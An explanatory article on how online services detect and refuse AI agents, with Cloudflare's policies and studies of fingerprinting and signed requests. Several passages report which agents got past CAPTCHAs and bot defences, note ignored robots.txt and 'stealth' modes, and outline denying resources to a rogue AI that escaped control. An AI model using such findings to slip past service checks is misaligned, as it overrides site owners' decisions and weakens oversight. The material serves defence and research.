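# How Websites, Software Platforms, Email Providers and Banks Refuse AI Agents

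## What does it mean for a service to refuse an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing, sending email or making payments, to reach a goal that a person has given it. Most of these actions happen on computers run by somebody else, such as a website, an email provider or a bank. Any of these services can deny the agent access, which is called service-side refusal. It is also called counterparty-side revocation, because the service is the other party to whatever the agent is trying to do.

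Website owners have turned away unwanted programs since the 1990s, but the traffic has changed. Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic for other people's websites, so it sees a great deal of the web, but it also sells tools for managing automated visitors and therefore has an interest in the subject. According to its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half the traffic reaching the sites on its network is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Some of these agents are consumer products, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which are mentioned in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

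### One agent and one invoice

Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop subscribes to an agent from a bookkeeping start-up and tells it to pay this month's timber bill. The start-up is the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent. It rents the agent's model from the developer that made it, and a cloud company runs the model on its machines.

The agent software gives the model a browser, tools and memory. It sends the model the goal and a description of the current screen. The model replies with an action, such as opening the newest message from the timber supplier. The software performs the action and reports the result. This cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the agent pays the bill or stops without paying it.

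The agent first connects to the workshop owner's mailbox through the email provider's API, an interface meant for programs instead of people. To use it, the agent needs an access token, a digital key that lets a program act in a user's account. The owner approved the token when signing up, and either the owner or the email provider can cancel it later without changing the owner's password.

The supplier has no API, so the agent opens the supplier's website in a browser on the start-up's cloud computers, which makes it a hosted agent. Each click sends a web request, a short message that asks the site for a page or submits a form. The request includes an IP address, the number that tells the site where to send its answer, which also roughly indicates whose network the visitor is on. It also includes a user-agent label, a line of text naming the visiting software. The term is older than AI agents,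 and every ordinary browser sends such a label. Google's label for its own web agent describes a normal Chrome browser and adds the word "Google-Agent". Cloudflare warns in its developer documentation that any program can send any label.

An agent's request may not go straight to the service. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company whose servers receive requests first, answer some from stored copies and filter the rest. Cloudflare (2026) says in *Your site, your rules* that more than 20% of web domains are behind its network. The owners of those sites can have Cloudflare refuse agents for them.

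Once past the filter, the agent logs in to the owner's account using their password. An account is the service's record of a customer and what that customer may do there, so the agent can now do whatever the owner can. It downloads the invoice, checks the amount, then logs in to the bank and orders the payment.

A local agent would do the same job from the owner's machine, often in the owner's browser. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that such agents can reach the credentials, email and financial accounts already in the browser, so a local agent might need no new token or password. Its requests would also come from the workshop's usual IP address.

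Any of the parties to this errand can stop it. They differ in how much else they stop.

| Party | Role in the example | What it can cut off | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model and controls access to it | The model, for this operator or for everyone | The agent software, with another developer's model |
| Model host | Runs the model on its machines | The model on those machines | The same model at another host |
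| Operator | The bookkeeping start-up | Its agent, for one customer or all | Other operators' agents |
| Network provider | Connects the start-up's computers to the internet | All traffic from those computers | The same agent on another connection |
| Content delivery network | Stands in front of the supplier's site | Visits to the sites behind it | Every site elsewhere |
| Service | The email provider, the supplier or the bank | The agent's access to that one service | The agent's access to the other two |
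| Account holder | The workshop owner | The agent's permission to act for the workshop | The agent's work for other customers |

### The developer's switch and the service's door

Developer-side revocation means that the maker of a model cuts off access to it or disables its ability to act, wherever the model is used. If the developer withdraws the model behind the start-up's agent, the agent stops reading mail, visiting suppliers and paying bills for all the start-up's customers at once, until the start-up connects a different model. A service can refuse agents that run on any model, but its refusal applies only to that service. The bank can refuse the agent without anyone's agreement, whichever company trained the model, but the agent can still read the workshop's mail and order more timber.

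The two also have different information. A developer that serves its own model knows which model is running and which customer is paying for it, though it may know little about what happens at the bank. The bank knows what the visitor is trying to do with the money, but it may not know that the visitor is a program, let alone which model chose the payment.

A refusal can affect a single user or everyone who uses the same agent. An operator such as the start-up stands between the service and many customers, so one customer's abuse can get the others refused too. Cloudflare describes a chain of trust from site owner to bot company to end user. For example, a site may trust the payments company Stripe but not everyone who has built Stripe's tools into a weekend project. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Google-Agent*, an entry in its public directory of bots, separates bots that their operator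 controls directly from bots that end users can steer. Rijo reports that by November 2026, Cloudflare's customers could act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else on the same agent. This works only if the operator passes on something that distinguishes its users.

### Models that nobody can recall

Revocation by the developer works only if the developer still controls the model, which is not true of a growing class of models. Training a language model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download.

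Open-weight models have "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), because anyone may already have copied the files and can pass them on indefinitely. Other copies still work if the developer deletes its own, and a safer version helps only where people choose to install it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce one, citing reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite a ban in the licence. Tse and colleagues find that many of the usual safety measures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

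Some copies can still be controlled. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. An operator without its own machines has to rent them from a company that can end the contract.

Open-weight models are easy to confuse with open-source agent software, but the difference affects who can cut an agent off. Agent software is open source when anyone may read, change and reuse its code. A hobbyist can run open-source agent software on a closed model by sending each step to the developer's API, and the developer can then block the hobbyist's access. A company can also sell a closed agent that runs on weights it downloaded, which the model's developer can't cut off. If the bookkeeping start-up had built its product that way, the top row of the table would no longer apply. The bank's row would stay the same, although how useful the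 bank's power is against such an agent depends on whether the bank can recognise it.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Much of the public argument about "blocking AI" is about programs that never log in. A crawler fetches many pages automatically. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect text to train models. Search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot, build an index so that a chatbot or search engine can find pages later. On-demand fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, get a page when a user asks a question that needs it. An agent also clicks, fills in forms, logs in and buys things.

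Cloudflare puts on-demand fetchers and browser-driving agents into one category, "Agent", because both act for a person who is often waiting for the result. That may be good enough for a newspaper, but a bank has more reason to distinguish them, because a browser-driving agent can move money out of an account, while a fetcher only reads pages.

AI companies disagree about whether a visit on a user's behalf counts as a robot's visit. Sites have long posted rules for robots in a public file called robots.txt. Anthropic promises to follow those rules for its fetcher as well as its two crawlers. OpenAI follows them for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot but warns that they "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the visit. Google lists its web agent among tools that "generally ignore" the file, for the same reason. This reasoning has some logic, since a person's browser doesn't consult robots.txt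 either. But it means that the web's oldest way of turning programs away is less effective against the most capable agents than against crawlers.

### Degrees of refusal

Refusal can range from a polite notice to the end of a customer relationship. The mildest form is a **stated request**, and robots.txt is the standard example. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for the file, asks crawlers to honour the rules but states that they "are not a form of access authorization", so a visitor that ignores them still gets the page.

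A **contract term** is a clause in the conditions of use that forbids or limits automated access. It doesn't block an agent by itself either, but the service can later cite it as grounds for closing an account or going to court.

A service begins to enforce its wishes with a **challenge**, a test that the visitor must pass before continuing. The test may be a CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle that is supposed to be easier for people than for programs, or a request for a code sent to the account holder's phone. Anthropic states that its crawlers will not try to get around CAPTCHAs. A challenge need not be a refusal for an agent on an errand, because the workshop owner can enter the code from the phone and let the agent continue. The service has then checked that a human consents, which may be all it needs for a payment.

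A **rate limit** caps how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. Cloudflare writes, in a position paper covered by Rijo, that agents work in parallel and run around the clock without tiring. A cap removes some of that advantage. It is useful against a program that tries ten thousand passwords, but it doesn't hinder one that pays a single bill.

**Read-only access** lets the agent view information but not change anything. The email provider can issue a token that lets the agent read messages but not send them, and the bank can show the agent a balance but reject its payment orders. The workshop's agent could find the invoice and report the amount, but its owner would have to make the payment. For many services this looks like the most attractive compromise, because it keeps most of the convenience and blocks the actions that are hardest to undo.

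A **block** turns away every request that the service attributes to the agent. Some services block specific agents by name. Others keep an allowlist, which admits the listed visitors and blocks all others of their kind. Both methods depend on the service identifying the agent correctly, which is hard when, as *FP-Agent* (2026) observes, browsing agents use real browsers and do what people do. Services can use fingerprinting, which recognises a kind of visitor from technical traits of its connection, browser or behaviour, or signed requests, which let an honest visitor prove who runs it.

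The last form of refusal is the **closed account**. The agent cannot get around it by changing its label or IP address, because the account no longer exists. The account holder loses it too. If the bank closes the workshop's account over a suspicious payment, the owner cannot pay the timber supplier by hand either, so a mistaken closure does far more harm than a mistaken CAPTCHA.

The order is rough, since read-only access to a bank account may hurt the workshop more than a block on a supplier's public catalogue. How much a service loses by refusing agents also depends on how many of its customers come through them. Cloudflare's paper argues that sites lose the option of blocking agents once most traffic comes from them. Rijo points out that the paper gives no figure for agents' current share of traffic and no date for when they will become the majority.

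### Why emergency planners look beyond the laboratories

Most plans for stopping a dangerous AI system start with the companies that build such systems or the chips that run them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, compare plans that all rely on substantial control over computing hardware. Their appendix considers an AI system that is already running out of control, or that a criminal is using for a large cyberattack. Authorities could try to trace the machines it runs on, for instance by IP address, and switch them off, but according to the paper, tracing could be "effectively impossible" if copies have spread to home computers.

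In the appendix, Barnett and colleagues also propose denying a rogue AI resources. Cloud providers, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork would apply strict identity checks, or demand proof that a customer is human, so that the AI could not rent computers, hold money or earn it. This is service-side refusal, so it would apply regardless of who trained the model or whether its weights were public. They present the proposal as one item in an initial list and do not estimate how well it would work.

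Researchers disagree about how much the open-weight case should matter in such planning. Barnett and colleagues argue that once a powerful model's weights are public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. Tse and colleagues accept that release is irreversible but leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Either way, a check strict enough to keep out a rogue system would also stop the workshop's agent, unless the bank could connect that agent with the customer who sent it.

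## How can a service tell that a visitor is an AI agent?

A service can check what a visitor declares, such as the name in its user-agent label, or look for signs of an agent in its connection, browser and behaviour. Declarations are easy to read, but they are also easy to fake. It is harder for an agent to disguise the other signs because it has to keep them all consistent, though the service must do more work to collect them.

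*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these signals in a single experiment. The researchers put a simple page with a clock on ten test sites, nine with different defences and one with none. The defences ranged from a robots.txt file to commercial CAPTCHAs, and two sites combined several. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, six AI agents made 1,079 visits to the sites, older kinds of bot made 330 and people made 40. To succeed, an agent had to fill in a form on the page and include a code that changed with every visit.

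Three of the agents ran on the researchers' laptops: Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome and the open-source programs OpenClaw and Crawl4AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and a product called Skyvern ran in the cloud. Another product, Browser Use, ran in both places.

### Robots.txt and the user-agent label

A robots.txt file can set different rules for different programs, so an owner can ask GPTBot to stay away entirely but let a search engine read everything except the checkout pages. The file does little to identify visitors, because it passes information from the site to the visitor. At most, a request for the file suggests that the visitor is a program, because ordinary browsers don't fetch it.

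Eleven of the 12 programs in the Lille and Rennes experiment, including all six agents, loaded the page even though robots.txt disallowed it. The exception was Scrapy, a tool for collecting pages in bulk, which obeys the file unless its user changes a setting. Crawl4AI can also obey the file, but that setting is off by default. Fayolle and colleagues add that some hosting companies don't let site owners edit their robots.txt file.

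A service can also refuse every request whose user-agent label contains a name on a blocklist. This can work well against crawlers from large AI developers, which often label them openly. In the experiment, the blocklist stopped only Scrapy. An agent that drives a real browser usually sends that browser's ordinary label, which, according to *FP-Agent*, is too generic to distinguish the agent from a person.

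A false label can still help the service detect an agent, because a script on the page can read the browser's version and compare it with the label. Fayolle and colleagues detected Crawl4AI this way, because its label gave an older version than the browser reported. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a University of Massachusetts Amherst study, found a similar contradiction in 93% of the requests from AutoGen, another open-source agent program. An ordinary browser's version should not normally contradict its label, so a mismatch is better evidence of an agent than the label alone.

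### The address a visit comes from

Several companies keep lists of which IP addresses belong to data centres and which have a history of abuse. Most people browse from homes, offices and phones, so a visit from a data centre probably comes from a program. But people who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through its own computers, may also appear to visit from a data centre.

This signal worked well against some hosted agents and badly against others. Fayolle and colleagues checked every address against a commercial database, which marked 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to a data centre, but only 1% of Skyvern's and 2% of those used by the standard cloud version of Browser Use. Each of those last two agents visited through more than 30 networks.

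Against local agents, address reputation hardly works at all. The agents on the researchers' laptops had the same addresses as the researchers.

### Signed requests

A label or an address can mislead because nothing links it to the company behind the visit. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, is meant to provide that link by having automated visitors sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026) drafted it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* while working at Cloudflare and Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, so it is official work in progress and may still change.

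The method relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical link between them. Whoever holds the private key can produce signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but cannot forge them. It works as follows:

1. The operator generates the pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. Each time the agent sends a request, its software signs certain parts of that request with the private key. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, these must include the name of the site or the full address of the page, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
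3. The software attaches the signature and a list of the signed parts. It can also add a line called Signature-Agent, which the IETF draft defines so that the site knows where to find the key.
4. The site, or the content delivery network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part, and the site can reject a signature that has expired.

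A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's private key signed a request to this site within the last few minutes or hours, depending on the expiry time. Someone who only copies the operator's user-agent label can't produce one. Someone who intercepts a signature can't use it on another site, and can use it on the same site only until it expires.

According to TinyFish, an operator may leave the contents of a request unsigned. If the workshop's agent sends the bank a payment order, its signature may cover the bank's name and the time but not the amount or the payee. The bank could then use that signature to recognise the sender, but not as the customer's signature on the payment.

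The name on the signature may not be the operator's either. Many operators rent browsers from a specialist company, and that company may sign the requests itself, as Cloudflare's Lee explained in *The age of agents* (2025). One such company, Browserbase, wrote that it could now "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. The signature proves only that a request came through Browserbase, so a site has to rely on Browserbase to choose and supervise its customers carefully. If the site stops trusting Browserbase's signature, it will turn away all of those customers. An operator can avoid this by using its own signature. Lee's example is a Cloudflare tool that scans web addresses using browsers that Cloudflare rents out, but signs with a separate key.

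A site can still refuse an agent that signs its requests. Cloudflare accepts signatures as one way to qualify for its list of verified bots, but it also gives every signed request from its own browser service a bot score of 1, its rating for traffic that is certainly automated. A site that wants no agents can use signatures to identify the ones that sign.

By contrast, a service can learn almost nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. People's browsers don't sign requests in this way, neither do many agents, and nobody can force criminals to do so. ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to the Lille and Rennes sites, but *FP-Agent* names Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that did not take part in the scheme. A service can therefore use signatures to admit agents it trusts, but if it refused every visitor without one, it would also lose its human customers.

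Some operators may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. The working group set aside 40 minutes for a separate proposal called "Anonymous Bot Authentication", according to its July 2026 agenda, published by the IETF.

### Traits of the connection and the browser

For visitors that don't identify themselves, a service can try fingerprinting. Researchers usually grade it with a score called F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged visits that really came from agents. Recall is the share of all agent visits that the detector flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

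F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. If one visitor in ten is an agent and a detector flags everyone, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18.

The fingerprinting studies sort visitors into several classes, such as "human", "Skyvern" and "Claude for Chrome". They calculate an F1 score for each class and report an average. A detector's average therefore falls when it mistakes one agent for another, even if it never mistakes a person for an agent.

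A server can first fingerprint a visitor when the visitor's browser opens an encrypted connection. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports, which varies with the software and its version. The server can condense this list into a short code and compare it with the codes of known programs before sending any of the page. In the Lille and Rennes experiment, every connection from ChatGPT Agent had the same code, which no other program had. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome used the same version of Chrome as the researchers, so their codes matched that browser's. A classifier using only the connection scored an F1 of 0.42 out of 1 across all classes.

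A script on the page can learn much more, including the screen size, the fonts, the number of processor cores and which permissions the browser grants. Hosted agents stand out because they tend to run on large numbers of near-identical machines. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual combination that *FP-Agent* recorded independently. Fayolle and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.93 with browser traits alone, and 0.99 with address, connection and browser traits together. With the combined traits, they could tell all six agents from humans and from one another.

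Some agent software has a "stealth" mode meant to make it look more human. Fayolle and colleagues found that switching it on often made the software look less human, because the altered values were inconsistent with one another.

*FP-Agent* was less successful with browser traits, reporting an F1 of about 0.8, mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The two studies collected different traits, which probably explains part of the difference in scores. The lower score came from confusing agents with one another, since no agent in the data shared a fingerprint with a person. But the students in the study used their own computers, and *FP-Agent* warns that agents and people could well share fingerprints in practice. For example, a local agent running in the workshop owner's browser could easily have the same fingerprint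 as the owner.

### Behaviour on the page

*FP-Agent* got much better results from behaviour. For the study, researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven agents each carried out 1,000 trials, divided among the three tasks, and 56 undergraduates contributed 546 sessions. A script recorded how each visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse.

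The clearest sign was the pointer. People move it continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they were about to click. Some agents pasted text or filled a whole field at once, and others pressed keys only a few thousandths of a second apart. People typed more slowly and far less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Agents scrolled in jumps, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did on average.

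A detector using only behaviour reached an F1 above 0.99, and one that also used browser traits got a perfect score. Speed also matters, because a shop gains little from recognising an agent that has already paid. The combined detector came close to its best result after about a minute, while most of the agents typically needed up to three minutes for a task.

Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. They sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each, recruited 30 people to do the same, and added 90 sessions by three traditional crawlers. The table compares the F1 scores from the three studies. A dash means the study did not report that signal separately.

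| Signal | Fayolle and colleagues | *FP-Agent* | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.54 | – | – |
| Connection | 0.42 | – | 0.74 |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.85 |
| Request headers, including the label | – | – | 0.79 |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | – | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All of the study's signals | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores may overstate how well detection works. In the study by Kang and colleagues, four of the six agents skipped the last page in every one of their 30 runs, and the detector could see which pages a visitor had opened, so part of its success may come from a quirk of that website. *FP-Agent* tested for this kind of problem by training its detector on two tasks and trying it on the third. Using behaviour alone, its F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but a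 service that relied on behaviour would do best to train a detector on its own pages.

The evidence about human visitors is limited. All 40 human visits in the Lille and Rennes experiment came from two laptops. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 use one of the researchers' laptops, so that study's human connection and browser data come from a single machine. The Davis students used their own computers, but students at one university are a narrow sample. People who navigate with a keyboard or screen reader may hardly move the mouse, and people with password managers fill in fields all at once. A detector trained on students' behavior could mistake either group for agents.

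The agents will change as well. The researchers mostly tested them with default settings, and *FP-Agent* concludes that with those settings they were not actively evading detection. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the Davis study, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several agents within four months. The tell-tale pointer behavior may not last either. Kang and colleagues recorded mouse movement between clicks from agents running on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models, although their software differed in part from the software tested at Davis. A detector also needs examples of each agent it is supposed to name, so it can't identify a new product by name until somebody has collected examples of it.

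These experiments compared sessions run entirely by an agent with sessions run entirely by a person. They left out the common situation in which the two share a session. For example, a workshop owner might log in to the bank by hand, let an agent prepare the payment and then take over again to approve it. It isn't obvious whether such a visit should be classified as human or agent.

### Agents that existing defences let in

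A detector that works on recorded data may not stop visitors in real time. Two local agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through all nine defences that Fayolle and colleagues set up. Claude for Chrome did so only with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model; with Opus 4.5, it was stopped by one of the CAPTCHAs.

That CAPTCHA, made by the company Prosopo, was the most effective single defence, and three of the six agents never got past it. Another defence, which makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page loads, blocked all the simple download programs but none of the agents. Combining several defences on one site stopped more agents, but Fayolle and colleagues warn that a series of tests also makes a site tiresome for people.

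Sometimes the agent itself refused to continue. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, and Claude models sometimes cited safety guidelines against bypassing such checks. The researchers counted these attempts as blocked. These refusals help the service, but they depend on the developer's rules for the model, and an operator can choose a model without such rules.

*FP-Agent* reports an even weaker result for Cloudflare. The researchers switched on both AI-bot controls in its free plan, and six of their seven agents still finished their tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, and probably recognised it because Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of bots.

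This comparison favors the researchers' detector because they trained it on the same seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers and on-demand fetchers. Neither study tested Cloudflare's paid protection. Fayolle and colleagues write that the paid versions of Cloudflare's bot-fighting tool offer more controls but use the same detection technology, so paying may not close the whole gap.

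### Naming the agent or its model

A service may want to know which agent is visiting so that it can, for example, refuse one that has caused trouble and admit the rest. Kang and colleagues identified the right agent product every time when they used a full session, but their F1 score was a little above 0.6 when they used only the first three requests.

Early in a visit, a detector has mostly the connection and the request headers, which looked almost the same for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. Using either signal alone, the detector had an F1 score of zero for the Gemini agent. It could reliably tell the three apart only by their behaviour. Kang and colleagues suggest that the agents may share some infrastructure, but their connections and headers could also have looked alike because they ran in the same test browser.

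Identifying the model inside an agent is harder than detecting the agent. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), an Oxford-led study, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues connected 14 models to the same agent software and asked them to answer questions using Wikipedia and find products on Amazon. A script recorded their clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. The researchers assumed that the website already knew the visitor was an agent, so they included no human visitors.

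The detector's average F1 score ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to recognise, with a score of 0.96 on one set of Wikipedia questions, while the lowest score for any model was 0.45. Most of the clues came from timing, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much those pauses varied. Random delays reduced the detector's accuracy, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of it.

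The fingerprint depends on both the model and the agent software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a detector on six models in one agent program and tested it on the same models in another, its F1 score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve. Training on both programs brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A detector trained on Wikipedia also did poorly on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon did poorly on Wikipedia. Even under good conditions, the detector needed about 100 recorded events to reach an F1 of 0.72, and a short task may produce far fewer.

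A service could therefore refuse one particular model, but it would need sample sessions from that model in each agent program its visitors use. This is a serious obstacle with open-weight models, which anyone can build into their own software. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a malicious website could use the same technique to identify a visiting model and then show it the kind of trap that works best against it.

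### How many of the refused visitors are people?

Even an accurate detector can lead a site to refuse many people if agents make up a small share of its traffic. Suppose a website receives a million visits, 2% of them from agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, and the site refuses every flagged visit. It would then refuse 19,000 visits from agents and 9,800 from people.

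| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Refused | 19,000 | 9,800 |
| Admitted | 1,000 | 970,200 |

The site refuses 28,800 visits, and 9,800 of those, or 34%, are from people. The share is this high, even though the site wrongly refuses only 1% of people's visits, because people make 49 times as many visits as agents.

The mix of visitors also affects F1. On this traffic the detector has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.95, so its F1 for spotting agents is 0.78. On equal numbers of agents and people, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.97. The published studies had far more agent sessions than human ones, which makes high precision even easier to achieve, so a service should not expect their scores to hold on its own traffic.

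The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If half the visits came from agents, as might happen when scarce concert tickets go on sale, only about 1% of those refused would be people. If agents stayed at 2% but the detector wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, the human share of refusals would drop from 34% to 5%.

The existing studies are too small to show which of those error rates is realistic. *FP-Agent* set aside a fifth of its sessions for testing, about 109 of them human, and its combined detector misjudged none. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would still make no mistakes on 109 human sessions about one time in three. Researchers would need thousands of sessions from many different people to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 0.1% rate with any confidence.

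The share of visitors that are agents is also uncertain and must vary widely between sites. Fayolle and colleagues left their test sites open to uninvited visitors between January and May 2026, apart from the weeks of the main experiment. They saw many crawlers and security scanners but no clear match with any of their six agents, although few people would have had reason to send an agent to an obscure page about clocks.

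## What did Cloudflare's default blocking show?

Few website owners check signatures or collect fingerprints themselves. Many leave that to Cloudflare, which sorts automated visitors into categories and lets each owner decide which to refuse. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, and over the next 16 months it extended similar controls to agents.

### What changed on 1 July 2025

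Cloudflare began asking everyone who added a new domain, such as the web address of a shop, whether to allow AI crawlers. This change was less drastic than it sounded in the press release, where Cloudflare (2025) described itself as the first internet infrastructure provider to block AI crawlers by default when they came without permission or payment. Sites already on the network kept their settings. Their owners could switch on a one-click block that Cloudflare had introduced in September 2024, and more than a million customers had already done so. Anyone could reverse the choice later.

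Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, explained the default blocking in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025). Search engines used to send visitors to the websites whose pages they copied, and the sites earned money from those visitors through advertising or subscriptions. AI companies copy the pages too, but their products answer users' questions directly, so few people click through to the sites. Prince wrote that it was 750 times harder to get a visitor from OpenAI than it used to be from Google, and 30,000 times harder from Anthropic. He did not explain how he got those figures.

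Cloudflare built the block to address this complaint from publishers. *Block AI Bots*, a page in Cloudflare's developer documentation, describes the old setting as a block on verified bots that collect text for training, plus some unverified bots that behave similarly. The setting covered single-purpose crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. It did not cover agents or Googlebot, which gathers pages for both search and training. If the timber supplier had joined Cloudflare that week and refused AI crawlers, the workshop's agent could still have logged in and downloaded its invoice.

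Cloudflare also gave site owners milder options. It let all customers limit the block to the parts of a site that carry advertising, and it offered to manage their robots.txt files.

### Charging crawlers instead of refusing them

On the same day, Cloudflare opened a private test of a scheme called pay per crawl. It made use of 402, "Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers had set aside decades earlier and that few sites had ever used. The scheme worked as follows:

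1. The owner set one price per request for the whole site, and chose for each crawler whether to admit it free, charge it or block it.
2. When a crawler that had to pay asked for a page, Cloudflare answered with code 402 and the price.
3. The crawler could repeat the request with a line accepting the price. It could also state the most it would pay in its first request and save a step.
4. Cloudflare delivered the page, recorded the charge, and later collected the money from the AI company and passed it to the owner.

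The crawler had to sign its requests using Web Bot Auth so that nobody could charge their crawling to another company. The price effectively blocked any crawler without a payment arrangement, but the crawler's operator could see that paying would give it access.

Cloudflare moved away from pay per crawl within a year. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company would instead pay publishers when their work shaped an AI answer, with the AI search firms Ceramic.ai and You.com as early partners. By 30 September 2026 the replacement was in beta. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing. Publishers therefore depend on AI companies to report their own use accurately, whereas Cloudflare could count the requests itself under pay per crawl.

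### From training crawlers to agents

In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single switch with separate settings for Search, Agent and Training. Every customer, including those on the free plan, could allow each kind of traffic, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. This was the first of these simple settings to cover agents.

Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) also announced new defaults for 15 September. On domains that joined the network after that date, Cloudflare would block Agent and Training traffic on pages with ads and allow Search traffic everywhere. It reasoned that an ad signals that the owner wants a person to see the page. The plan would have done little to stop agents from acting, because banks and wholesale suppliers seldom put ads on their payment and invoice pages. The workshop's agent would have been blocked mainly when reading the news.

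Cloudflare's directory of bots has a class called "Transact", for bots that complete a checkout on a user's behalf. But the switches that every customer could use covered only Search, Agent and Training. A site owner who wanted to let agents compare prices but not place orders needed a more specific rule.

It is unclear whether the planned block on agents ever took effect. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* reported that Cloudflare revised its plans on 21 August. New customers would say whether their site earned money from advertising. Sites that did would start with a rule against training, and other sites would start with no restrictions. The article describes no default for agents under the revised rules, but its timeline still lists the July plan for 15 September. Cloudflare's *Changelog*, a running list of product updates, also still carried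 the July plan in late November, although as an old entry. The August rules are later and more detailed, so new sites probably start with agents allowed.

### The exception for Google, Apple and Microsoft

The more contentious part of the July plan concerned Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, which each collect pages for both search and training under one name. Cloudflare said that from 15 September it would judge such mixed crawlers by the strictest rule that applied to them. A site that blocked training would then have blocked Googlebot as well, and could have disappeared from Google's search results.

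Few site owners would want to block search. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search. Blocking only AI crawlers may also reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

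The August revision offered mixed crawlers a way to stay. Their operators would have to respect a no-training rule in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show owners which pages they had made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training did not hurt a site's search results. On 15 September Cloudflare announced what Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls an "Accountable" designation, agreed with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The training control now has four settings:

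| Setting | Training-only crawlers | The three Accountable crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, so the site loses search traffic |

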